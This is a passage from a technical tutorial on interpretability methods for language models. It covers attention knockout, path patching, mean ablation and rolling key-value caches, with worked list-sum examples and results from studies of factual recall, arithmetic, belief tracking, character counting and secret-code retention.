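$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d} + M_{t,i})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d} + M_{t,j})}$$

The mask is $-\infty$ where position $t$ may not read position $i$, and 0 everywhere else. Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, the blocked position gets a weight of exactly zero. Setting its score to 0 would not work, because $\exp(0) = 1$ and the position would still get some attention. The experiment has four steps:

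1. Choose the source positions, whose information should not get through, the target positions, which may no longer read them, and the layers.
2. Set the mask to $-\infty$ for those pairs in every head of those layers, and run the model.
3. Compare the output with that of a normal run.
4. Block a different set of connections in the same layers as a control.

A common score is the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer, which *Map the Flow* (2025) writes as

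$$\frac{p_{\text{blocked}} - p_{\text{normal}}}{p_{\text{normal}}} \times 100$$

If blocking lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, the score is −60%. Because any block changes the computation, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) also blocks other kinds of connections in the same layers as a control.

### Cutting routes in 2, 3, 1, 4

The table shows the total at position 4 for the four small models described earlier, with every blocked number counted as zero.

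| Mechanism | Position 4 cut off from positions 1 and 2, all layers | Position 4 cut off from position 3, all layers | Position 4 cut off from position 3, layer 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained update | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Stored at position 2 and re-read | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Rederivation | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Partial aggregates | 5 | 9 | 10 |

When position 4 can't read positions 1 and 2, only the chained model still answers 10, because it takes the total of 6 from position 3. The other three models need something from position 1 or 2, so they can add only 1 + 4.

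Blocking attention from position 4 to position 3 in every layer makes all four models answer incorrectly. The chained model loses access to the total of 6, while the others lose access to the input number 1, which they need. The wrong answers differ here, but a real model's errors are rarely this clear, and a researcher would probably see only that accuracy fell.

The second cut becomes useful if it starts after position 4 has read the input number. By the end of layer 2, the other three models have read everything they use from position 3, so starting the cut at layer 3 doesn't affect their answers. The chained model fails because the total at position 3 exists only after layer 2. Starting at layer 2 would be too early, since the model with the stored total reads the 1 in that layer and would answer 9.

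In a real model, the researcher has to find out which layers read the input number, for example with prompts that require only the number at position 3, not a total. Blocking attention to positions 1 and 2 avoids this problem because the block can cover every layer.

### Blocked attention goes elsewhere

When some positions are blocked, a real softmax spreads their weight over the remaining positions, because the weights must still add up to 1. This differs from counting the blocked numbers as zero.

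The rederiving model, which averages the numbers and multiplies by 4, can pass this test for a chained update by coincidence. When position 4 can attend only to the 1 and its own 4, it gives half its attention to each. The average is still 2.5 and the answer is still 10, because the blocked numbers, 2 and 3, have the same average as 1 and 4.

The coincidence disappears when the blocked numbers change. For 5, 3, 1, 4, the rederiving model still outputs 10 under the block, while the chained model outputs the correct total, 13. The test should therefore cover many lists and check whether the output changes with the numbers that position 4 can't read.

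Researchers can also set the blocked values to zero and leave the attention weights unchanged. The average is then (0 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 1.25, and the rederiving model answers 5. Geva and colleagues say that zeroing values has the same blocking effect as their method, but the two give different answers in this example. Zeroing also shrinks the output of attention, which could itself disturb a real model. Replacing the values with those from another run avoids both problems.

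Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, did this with Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model that takes images and text. They showed it a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside the star. The model picks the panel at the word "star" and reads the letter from the image later, at the colon just before its answer. The researchers replaced the values that 16 attention heads read at the colon with values from a run in which the model had picked a different panel, and kept the attention weights fixed. The model then gave the letter from the other panel in 87.5% of cases.

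In the ordinary knockout, which blocked the 16 heads from attending to any of the text, the model gave the right answer in only 7.8% of cases. In the control, which blocked 16 random heads from the same layers, it did so in 99.8%. Shifted attention alone therefore does not explain the damage.

### Finding out when information moves

To find the layers where one position reads information from another, researchers block attention between them in a band of neighbouring layers, measure how much the model's performance drops, then move the band up and repeat. *Deneb-Vritra*, for example, uses bands of four layers and moves them two layers at a time. The drop should be largest when the band covers the layers where the target position reads what it needs.

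Geva and colleagues blocked attention between positions to study how models recall facts. They took sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, and the other words express the relation. They tested a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly. They blocked the last position from reading either the subject or the other words, in bands of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J.

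Blocking attention from the last position to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle to upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation from the other words first and then take in information from the subject. The order was the same whether the subject came first in the sentence or later.

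They then let the last position read only one of the subject's tokens. Access to the last subject token usually preserved the answer, while access only to an earlier one typically reduced the answer's probability by 50% to 100%. So the model gathers information about the subject at the subject's last token, and the last position reads it there. This resembles a stored state, although the fact comes from training and not from a quantity that changes through the text.

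When the researchers zeroed the MLP outputs at the last subject token in the early layers of GPT-2, the share of subject-related words among the representation's top 50 readings fell by about 88%. Zeroing attention outputs reduced that share by less than 30%, which suggests that the early MLPs contribute more than attention to building this representation.

Later work supports part of this account and complicates the rest:

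- *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found the same drop in late-middle layers when it blocked the subject in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, which are state-space models.
- *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the experiment with a narrower definition of the relation words and placed both movements in the same range, layers 10 to 20.
- *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more at the last subject token than the MLPs do.
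- Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied which layers the subject has to pass through in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They found that most facts need several layers, often not next to each other, and that most also have at least one alternative set of layers that works.

The width of the band of blocked layers affects what the experiment can detect. Blocking attention to the relation words in a single layer of GPT-2 had no significant effect, probably because the model reads them over several layers. Wider bands gave larger drops but show less precisely at which layers the model reads the words.

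Blocking a wide band of layers can still miss a read that happens twice. In another of Gandikota and colleagues' tasks, the model lists the letters from several panels, separated by commas. At each comma it needs to know which panel the last letter came from. Blocking the comma from reading that letter made the model repeat it in 67.8% of cases. But when the block covered only layers 0 to 24 of the 36, or only layers 20 to 35, 96.9% of the answers survived. The comma can read the letter in either the early or the late layers, so a sliding band would wrongly suggest that it does not need the letter.

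Blocking attention over a growing range of layers avoids this mistake. The range starts at the lowest layer and extends upwards, or starts at the top and extends downwards, until it covers the whole network. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) masked the tokens that make a model switch language, both in single layers and over growing ranges, to find by which layer the model had read them. It identified layers 0 and 17 as critical.

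### The first token

Many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token, even if it carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of this behaviour, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. Blocking attention to the first token shifts a large share of the weight to other positions at once, which can damage the output even if the model uses no information from that token.

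Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position considerably lowered the probability of the answer, whichever token was there. When they repeated their main experiment with the first position always readable, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the other words in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The peaks for the relation and the subject remained, so the conclusion about the order of events still holds, but the original figures overstate how much the answer depends on those words.

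In the list 2, 3, 1, 4, the 2 is in the first position, so blocking attention to positions 1 and 2 would confound the effect of losing a number with the effect of losing the first token. Putting a start marker or filler text before the list avoids this, as long as its first token stays readable in every run.

### Neighbours and relays

When position 4 is blocked from reading positions 1 and 2, position 3 can still read them, either before the block starts or in the same layers, and pass their information on. Geva and colleagues list this leakage as a limitation and say they block a range of layers instead of one to reduce it. Blocking a range reduces earlier reads by position 4 itself, but neighbouring positions can still take in the information.

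*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) blocked attention from the words around a name to the name itself, then restored it in one group of layers at a time. One or two layers of attention were enough for those words to take in information that the model later needed to copy the name. Blocking attention only from the middle of the network onward may therefore be too late to prevent this transfer.

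In Gandikota and colleagues' first task, the panel that the model picks at the word "star" has to reach the colon. The tokens in between turned out to be a second route:

| Blocked from reading the shape word | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The colon only | 99.7% |
| The tokens in between only | 90.6% |
| The colon and the tokens in between | 25.3% |
| Control: both blocked from the token before the shape word | 99.9% |

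A researcher who ran only the first experiment would conclude that the colon does not need the shape word. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) reports a similar case in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The prompt said "My dog's name is Pepper" and asked for the name. Blocking the answer position from reading "Pepper" removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, and only when the block covered layers 23 to 27. The paper attributes the remaining benefit to relay tokens. The result comes from only seven facts.

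Blocking attention from more positions in stages shows whether information reaches the answer position directly or through other positions. *Back to the Question* (2026) does this to study how irrelevant images distract models. It first stops only the answer position from attending to those images, then a wider set of text positions, and finally every position outside the images. If the effect appears only with the wider sets, the information was relayed through other positions.

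Relays should be blocked together, because one can make up for another. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) disrupted the middle tokens of words split into several tokens. In four-token words, disrupting them all at once did 1.4 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. In five-token words, it did 1.6 times as much. Later components can also compensate for a blocked route, an effect called self-repair.

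Relays also complicate the result for a chained update, because a chained update is itself a relay. In the list 2, 3, 1, 4, suppose the model still answers 10 when position 4 can't read positions 1 and 2, but answers 5 when position 3 can't read them either. The information then passes through position 3, but position 3 may hold the total of 6 or just copies of the 2 and the 3. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes a relay without a running state. When a text swaps the contents of boxes, information about the swap passes through intermediate positions, but the model applies it only when it answers, without storing an updated list. Distinguishing a stored total from stored copies requires more than blocking, such as patching position 3 between the lists 5, 3, 1, 4 and 3, 5, 1, 4, as described earlier.

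### Arithmetic at the last token

*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) examines where models do mental arithmetic. The prompts were sums such as "42 + 20 - 15 =", with two or three numbers from 0 to 100, which the model had to answer directly. A model could carry a subtotal forward from the second number, or it could leave all the arithmetic to the last token. To test the second possibility, the researchers simultaneously removed as much communication between positions as they could while the model still answered correctly.

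In the first stage, every position waits. For the first $W$ layers, no position may use information about the other numbers in its own prompt. To enforce this, the researchers replaced the vector at each position $t$ with an average, a method they call context-aware mean ablation (CAMA):

$$\tilde h_t^{(W)} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, h_t^{(W)}(x') \;\big|\; x'_t = x_t \,\big]$$

The average is over prompts $x'$ of the same form that have the same token at position $t$ but different numbers elsewhere. For example, if the first number in the list 2, 3, 1, 4 can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, CAMA replaces the vector at the 3 with the average of the vectors at that position after each of those four numbers. The result still encodes the 3, its place and the kind of task, but not the 2 or the total of 5. In a chained model, the average total there would be 5.5 whatever the first number was.

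In the next two stages, the researchers used a mask, which they call attention-based peeking (ABP), to specify which positions each position could attend to. Every position except the last could attend only to itself and the start marker. The last position could attend to every position for a few layers, and after that only to itself and the marker. The researchers kept the marker available throughout because removing it ruined the model's performance.

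The researchers measured faithfulness, the share of the full model's correct answers that the reduced model also gets right. In Llama 3 8B, on sums of the form A + B + C, faithfulness stayed high when the positions waited for up to 15 of the model's 32 layers and collapsed at 16. Stopping the other positions from reading one another in the later layers did not reduce faithfulness. The last position then needed only layers 15 and 16, counting from 0, to read the numbers. The researchers call the reduced model the All-for-One subgraph, and they also applied it to other sums and to Llama 3.1 8B.

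| Sum | Llama 3 8B, accuracy of full model | Llama 3 8B, faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy of full model | Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% | 95.3% | 77.1% |
| A − B | 89.9% | 98.7% | 51.8% | 88.9% |
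| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 50.3% |
| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 88.7% | 81.4% | 77.9% |

The low score for A − B + C in Llama 3 8B matters little, because the full model also gets most of those sums wrong. The results are weaker for multiplication and for older models. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J could handle only two numbers, and the full models were right at most 58% of the time. Their best subgraphs waited for nine layers, needed seven or eight layers to read the numbers, and had a faithfulness of 44% to 79%.

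The way of making positions wait turned out to be crucial. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four alternatives to CAMA in the same subgraph:

- copying each token's input vector straight to the end of the waiting stage;
- averaging over prompts made of random tokens;
- letting each position read only itself and the start marker;
- running each token through the layers alone, with only the start marker before it.

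All four had a faithfulness of zero. The third is attention knockout applied from the bottom layer, so a complete block on its own would have suggested that early communication between the numbers is essential. CAMA shows that the model mainly needs the general context it builds in those layers, such as the fact that the input is a sum. Because CAMA erases the other numbers without removing this context, it can correct for information that has already spread to neighbouring positions.

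In the full Llama 3 8B model, the researchers blocked the last position from attending to anything but itself and the start marker, one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 hurt performance on every kind of sum, and blocking layer 16 hurt performance on all but two. Accuracy on A + B + C was 98.8% after they removed the 59 least important of the 64 heads in these two layers. The five remaining heads had also mattered in the subgraph, where three of them attend mainly to the first, second and third numbers respectively.

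This is good evidence that Llama rederives short sums at the last position. The full model might still compute A + B at the second number, but it does not need that result to answer. Tang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the contents of boxes. However, the experiment used only three numbers, which one position can easily read directly. It did not test longer lists, where a running total would save more work. Each number also had to be a single token, which excludes models such as Qwen and Gemma that split numbers into digits.

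The subgraph handled "The sum of A and B is" perfectly but failed, with faithfulness between 0.1% and 2%, when the same sums appeared in a story about cookies or in a line of Python. The full model answered at least 99% of these correctly. Answering those prompts requires something the subgraph removes, which could be a total passed between positions or just the link between a number and the person or variable it belongs to.

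## Patching single routes between positions

Blocking attention removes everything a later position reads from an earlier one. Path patching replaces only what one part of the model sends to another, using values from a donor run. This can show whether a late position reads an early total directly or through the positions in between. It can also show whether the late position reads the total itself or whether the total only affects where that position attends.

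### The procedure

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the method while tracing how GPT-2-small chooses between two names. The sender is an attention head whose output they change. The receiver is an input to a later head, or the last vector before the output. The method takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the donor input and save its activations.
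2. Run it on the recipient input and save those activations too.
3. Run the recipient input again with the sender's output taken from the donor. Hold every other attention head at its original output, let the MLPs recompute, and record what the receiver would now get.
4. Run the recipient input once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded value. Everything after the receiver recomputes as usual. Measure how the answer changes.

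Holding the other heads fixed in the third run stops the change from reaching the receiver through other positions. The MLPs can recompute their outputs because they don't move information between positions.

A head has three inputs, the query, key and value, and each can be the receiver. Suppose a head at position 4 reads from position 2, and the donor changes the total at position 2 from 8 to 5. Patching only the value tests whether the head passes the total on, and patching only the key tests whether the total affects how much position 4 attends to position 2. The query comes from position 4, so a change at position 2 can affect it only if an earlier layer has already brought the change to position 4.

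### Direct and relayed effects

A researcher can find out how a state moves between positions without picking out individual heads. They patch the whole vector at the early position and hold every position between it and the late one at its original values in all higher layers. Any change that still reaches the late position is the direct effect. The edit-and-restore test on 2, 3, 1, 4, described earlier, is the simplest case.

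Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, connect such experiments to definitions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let $s$ be the original state at the early position and $s'$ the donor's. Let $M(s)$ be the activations at the positions in between when the early state is $s$, and let $Y$ be the result at the late position, which depends on both. Then

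$$\text{total} = Y(s', M(s')) - Y(s, M(s))$$

$$\text{direct} = Y(s', M(s)) - Y(s, M(s))$$

$$\text{relayed} = Y(s, M(s')) - Y(s, M(s))$$

The relayed effect is the indirect effect in Pearl's terms. Researchers can measure it by having the late position read the original vector at the early position and the changed vectors at the positions in between.

If $Y$ adds what arrives by the two routes, the direct and relayed effects sum to the total effect, but otherwise they may not. Suppose position 3 copies the total at position 2, and position 4 reads both the original and the copy. The MLP at position 4 takes the larger of the two and adds the last two numbers, 1 and 4. The total at position 2 is 5 for the list 2, 3, 1, 4 and 8 for the list 5, 3, 1, 4. The table shows the answer at position 4 when the donor changes this total.

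| Recipient | Donor | No patch | Both routes | Direct route only | Relayed route only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 5, 3, 1, 4 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 5, 3, 1, 4 | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 13 | 10 | 13 | 13 |

In the first row, each route alone raises the answer by 3, and both together also raise it by 3, so the separate effects add up to 6 but the total effect is 3. In the second row, neither route alone changes the answer, but both together lower it by 3.

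Researchers sometimes subtract the direct effect from the total effect and treat the difference as the relayed effect. In the first row the difference is 0, although the relayed route alone can raise the answer. In the second row it is −3, although the relayed route alone does nothing. Measuring each route separately and swapping the donor and the recipient is safer.

### A repeated name

Wang and colleagues developed path patching on sentences like the earlier example that names Mary and John, then says that John gave a drink to someone, so that the right continuation is "Mary". GPT-2-small prefers the right name in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The donor sentences had the same form but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. The researchers worked backwards from the output, and at each step searched for the heads that affect the ones they had just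 found:

- Three heads at the last position have the strongest positive direct effect on the answer. They attend to "Mary" and copy it.
- Four heads affect the queries of those three. They read mainly from the second "John" and reduce the attention that the copying heads pay to the first "John".
- Four heads at the second "John" supply the values that the previous group reads. Two of them attend to the first "John" and two to the word after it.

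The model therefore detects at the second "John" that the name is a repeat and stores this result there, where the last position reads it. However, the result isn't a state that later text updates.

The researchers then tested what the stored result contains by patching in the output of the second group of heads from sentences that changed either the repeated name or its place. With random names in the same places, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right name but the places of the two names swapped, it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". The stored result is therefore mostly a pointer to the position of the first "John", and only partly the name itself. Adding text before the sentence didn't change the answer, so the pointer probably gives the distance between the two occurrences.

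The inheritance test can miss a stored state if later positions carry only its location (a pointer). Editing the state's content at those positions will have no effect, even though the model depends on the stored information.

### Testing a set of routes

Wang and colleagues changed one route and looked for damage. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method to any set of routes and reversed the test. The researcher names the routes that should matter, sends the donor's values along all the others, and checks whether the output stays the same. Where two routes share a component, the method makes a separate copy of it for each route, so that one can carry the original values and the other the donor's. The score is

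$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with the named routes intact}}{\text{average change with none intact}}$$

They applied this to induction heads, which continue repeated text. In "I missed you so bad I missed you so", the model should predict "bad". In the usual account, a first-layer head records at "bad" that the previous word was "so". At the final "so", a second-layer head then attends to the position with that record and copies the word there. The query, key and value each have their own route, so each can be tested separately. The model had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, and the table shows the proportion explained.

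| Routes kept intact | Value | Query | Key | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Also other first-layer heads reading the same tokens | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

The value depends mostly on the copied word itself. The key also depends on earlier words, and extending the key and query routes to the last three tokens raised the combined score to 55.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked at words that the reduced model predicted badly and found that one of the two induction heads also attends to words that tend to recur, whatever came before them. Adding routes for this behaviour raised the score to 73.5%. An account that seemed plausible for each input separately thus explained little when all three had to hold at once.

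### Stories with two characters

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used patching with frozen positions to work out what a large model stores as it reads a story. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. If that character couldn't have seen it being filled, the answer is "unknown". The main results come from Llama 3 70B, with 80 pairs of stories per experiment.

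According to Prakash and colleagues, the model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID that marks it as the first or second of its kind. By the middle layers, the vector at "beer" holds the first drink's ID and copies of the IDs for the first character and the first container. When a question names Bob and the bottle, their IDs reach the last token, where the model finds the drink with matching IDs. It first fetches only that drink's ID, then uses it a few layers later to fetch the word "beer". The paper calls each of these steps a lookback.

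The clearest evidence comes from patching the last token's vector. Suppose the recipient story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". The donor story's answer is "tea", the first drink it mentions. Patching after layer 56 makes the model answer "tea", because the vector already holds that word. Patching between layers 34 and 52 makes it answer "beer". Copying the donor's answer would have given "tea", so at these layers the last token must hold something like "the first drink", which the model then looks up in the recipient story.

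To find out what the drink tokens hold, the researchers swapped the order of the two sentences in the donor and patched each drink token with the same drink's token from the donor. Only the word's place in the story differed, so the experiment meets the same-token condition. Patching in layers 33 to 38 made the model switch to the other drink.

To test where the marks come from, the researchers had to freeze one route. They patched the character and container tokens from a donor prompt that mentioned them in the opposite order. When the rest of the model could recompute, the answer barely changed, because the marks at the drinks and the marks that the question picks up both changed and still matched. When the researchers held the drink tokens at their original values, only the question's marks changed, and in layers 20 to 34 the model named the other drink. The total effect was close to zero,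 so an ordinary patch would have suggested that these tokens don't matter, even though their effect through one route was large.

In these results, the drink token stores facts about earlier words and a later position retrieves them. The results don't show the model updating a running state, because nobody refills a container. Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 405B gave the same pattern, and so did Qwen with three characters. The order of mention plays a similar role in the boxes task that Tang and colleagues studied.

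### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) studies a state that changes with every token, the number of characters so far in the current line. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track this count to predict when a line will end in text with a fixed line width. A linear probe recovers the count after the second layer with an $R^2$ of 0.985.

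A strictly chained update can't explain the character count, because after two layers the chain covers at most three tokens, while a 150-character line has more than 30. The model rebuilds the count at each token, mostly from the last newline and the recent tokens. Gurnee and colleagues identified five important heads in the first layer. Each attends to the newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, and the heads switch at different distances from the newline.

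One of the five heads attends to the newline for about four tokens, during which its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters. Once it stops attending to the newline, it defaults to about 40 characters, roughly eight tokens of average length, and adjusts this estimate down or up if the tokens it reads are shorter or longer than average. Together the five heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. By the depth rule, attention in the first layer can read only tokens and their positions, so this first estimate is a clear case of rederivation.

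The second layer may carry a small amount of state forward. Eleven heads across the two layers raise the $R^2$ to 0.97. The weights of the second-layer heads show that they use both the token lengths and the first-layer estimates in the vectors they read. Some of those vectors belong to earlier tokens, so the refined count may partly depend on earlier counts. The weights alone don't show how large this dependence is, because the earlier estimates weren't patched.

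In contrast, the model stores the line width and re-reads it. It computes the width at the newline tokens, and at later tokens it compares the current count with that width by matching queries to keys. Certain heads attend strongly to the newline when the count is slightly below the width, so the amount of attention indicates that the line is nearly full. Patching only the values that these heads read would miss the comparison.

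Gurnee and colleagues also changed the count directly. In a prompt with 42 characters on the current line, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Changing the activations along six directions was enough to alter whether the model started a new line, which shows that the prediction uses the count. The experiment doesn't test whether one token's count depends on the previous token's, because they set both counts.

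Inserting into the text the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in a list of code changes, gave further evidence about which positions matter. Some of the counting heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

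### Clashes, search order and shared work

Freezing part of a model can combine values that don't fit together. Prakash and colleagues met this problem when their stories also said whether one character could see the other's actions. They patched in values from a story where this was different. Patching only the sentence about seeing changed the model's answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Neither patch worked in the layers between, where the information moves. The sentence and the later tokens hold matching marks that let attention connect them, and patching one side alone breaks the match. Patching both sides worked from layer 10 onwards.

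Gurnee and colleagues avoided a similar clash when they edited the counts for two tokens. The last token was six characters further along the line than the one before it, so they kept the two edited counts six apart.

The result of a search can also depend on the order in which routes are tested. In the second row of the earlier table, both the direct and relayed routes exist, but patching the direct route has no effect. A researcher who marks it as unimportant and leaves it patched will find that the relayed route matters, and will conclude that the model relays the total. Starting with the relayed route leads to the opposite conclusion, because the search identifies only the route tested last.

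When Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that copy "Mary" in GPT-2-small, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads did the copying instead. Their first search had given those other heads little weight. They added eight of them to the circuit, which then had 26 heads and reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference when averages replaced the output of all other heads. To check whether the circuit was still missing anything, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results were close when they chose the heads at random, but when they searched for the choices that made the results differ most, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the full model's original logit difference.

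A high score for a set of routes doesn't rule out other routes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare the problem to a majority vote. If five components always vote the same way, any three determine the outcome, so those three pass a test of sufficiency even though the other two also vote. In GPT-2-small, 8 of 144 heads were enough to recover 98.0% of the effect in a task about continuing a range of numbers, but the other heads could still contribute. Two routes can also cancel each other, so that each seems important when changed alone but changing both together has no effect.

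When many heads contribute to the same computation, patching them one at a time can make each look unimportant. For example, one of the heads that detect the end of a line gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, and only the sum of several heads distinguishes the two. The whole-position version of the test avoids part of this problem when checking whether a state moves forward. It patches everything a late position can read from an early one, through any number of heads. The search for individual heads begins only after an effect appears.

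## Keeping cached states after the text is gone

Patching, editing and blocking interfere with a model's computation. A researcher can instead leave the activations alone and remove the text that produced them. Two runs end with the same visible tokens. In one, the model keeps the keys and values it computed for those tokens while earlier text was present. In the other, it recomputes them from the visible tokens alone. Cached and recomputed states match, apart from rounding, when the model sees the same text both times, so any larger difference between these runs must come through the retained states.

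Suppose a model has read 2, 3, 1 and the researcher deletes the cache entries for the first one or two numbers before the model reads the 4. The table shows the total at position 4 for the four small models described earlier, counting every missing number as zero.

| Mechanism | Entry 1 deleted | Entries 1 and 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Chained update | 10 | 10 |
| Stored at position 2 and re-read | 10 | 5 |
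| Partial aggregates | 10 | 5 |
| Rederivation | 8 | 5 |
| Any, with the visible numbers recomputed | 8 | 5 |

If the retained run beats the recomputed run, the surviving positions contain information about the deleted text. That information could be a total, or only a copy of a deleted number. If the two runs tie, the model may still carry its state forward, because it may have stored the total at the deleted positions.

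### A rolling cache and its reach

DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, delete entries continuously. Their rolling cache keeps at most $W$ positions:

1. Process the first $W$ tokens and store their keys and values.
2. Process the next token, which can read all the stored positions.
3. Store the new token's keys and values, and delete the oldest position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the text ends.

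The model never recomputes a retained state, so a state can reflect text that has since left the cache. To find how far back this influence can go, suppose each position can read $W$ positions, counting itself. Let $R_l$ be the greatest distance back that a vector can depend on after $l$ layers. Before any attention, a vector depends only on its own token, so $R_0 = 0$. In each layer, a position reads others up to $W-1$ places back, and those may already depend on tokens $R_l$ places further back. Therefore

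$$R_{l+1} = R_l + (W-1), \qquad R_L = L(W-1)$$

With $W = 3$ and two layers, position 10 can read position 8, which has already read position 6, so the reach is 4 tokens. With $W = 512$ and 32 layers, as in Llama 3.1 8B, the reach is 16,352 tokens. Recomputing the last $W$ tokens limits the reach to $W-1$ for any number of layers. The exact reach of the algorithm above is slightly longer, $LW$, because a new token reads $W$ stored positions as well as itself.

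The formula gives an upper limit on how far information can travel and doesn't measure how much of it travels that far. Because of this limit, a rolling cache can carry a state indefinitely only if the model writes the state out as text.

### A secret code leaves the window

DeLise and Cromelin tested five models without any extra training: Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B. Each prompt gave a code, as in "The secret code is: ER", continued with filler about trees, roads and weather, and ended by asking for the code. With $W = 512$, they compared three conditions:

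- The rolling cache processes the whole prompt but keeps only the newest 512 positions.
- The last-window run processes only the final 512 tokens, from scratch.
- The full-prompt run processes everything under the model's normal attention rules.

They compared the logits of four possible codes, each a single token, and counted a trial as correct if the right one had the highest logit, so chance is 25%. The prompt did not list the options. Each combination of model, condition and distance had 100 trials.

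The offset measures how far the code lies before the start of the final 512-token window. At offset 0, the code is the first token in that window. At offset +1, the code is outside the window, but the last token of the prompt can still read the code's cached state because the rolling cache deletes the oldest position only after each token is processed. From offset +2 onwards, the last token can't read it.

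At offset +1, the rolling cache scored 100% in all five models, while the last-window run averaged 24.4%. The models could still read the code's own state at that offset, so the gap does not show that any later token holds the code. Once that state was no longer readable, the models' results differed. A second experiment introduced the code with a longer phrase, "The secret code is defined by the following identifier:". The table gives the accuracy of the rolling cache.

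| Model | Short phrase, offset +2 | Long phrase, offset +2 | Long phrase, offset +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | 30% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | 35% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

The full-prompt run stayed near perfect at every offset.

### Processed in context, or held by a later token

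A retained state can help in two ways. The code's own state can record that its token is the secret code, based on the words before it. Alternatively, a later token's state can hold the code itself.

In the long-phrase test, both runs contain the code at offset 0, but the whole phrase that defines it has left the final window. The rolling cache averaged 95.8% and the last-window run 40.2%. The code token is the same in both, so the difference comes from the context in which the model processed it.

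From offset +2, a later token must hold the code, but that token could belong to the question. The question is about ten tokens long, and at offset +2 every token except the last could still read the code directly. The words "secret code" in the question could therefore have read the code and passed it to the last token, even if no filler token had stored it. At offset +10, the code leaves the cache at about the point where the question begins, so Mistral's and Glimmer's scores at that offset are better evidence that tokens before the question held the code.

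A third experiment removes the ambiguity by using longer distances. The prompt says that the secret is the value after a certain marker. After 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler, the marker appears with the code, followed by more filler and the question. The code is either still in the final window or 32 to 256 tokens outside it, in which case it left the window before the question started.

When the definition was fewer than 512 filler tokens before the marker and the code had left the cache, Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. When the definition was at least 512 tokens before the marker, the model could no longer read it on reaching the code, so it had to get the information about which marker mattered from the filler. Mistral and Glimmer remained highly accurate as long as the code was in the cache, while the other three models declined. When the code had also left the cache, Glimmer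 averaged 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%, and the others were close to chance.

These behavioural results show that some retained state supports the answer, but not which one, and a model needs only enough information to choose among four codes. DeLise and Cromelin point out that a failure doesn't prove the information is gone, because the model may be unable to use it. The rolling cache also deletes the first token, which many attention heads rely on, so low scores may partly reflect general disruption.

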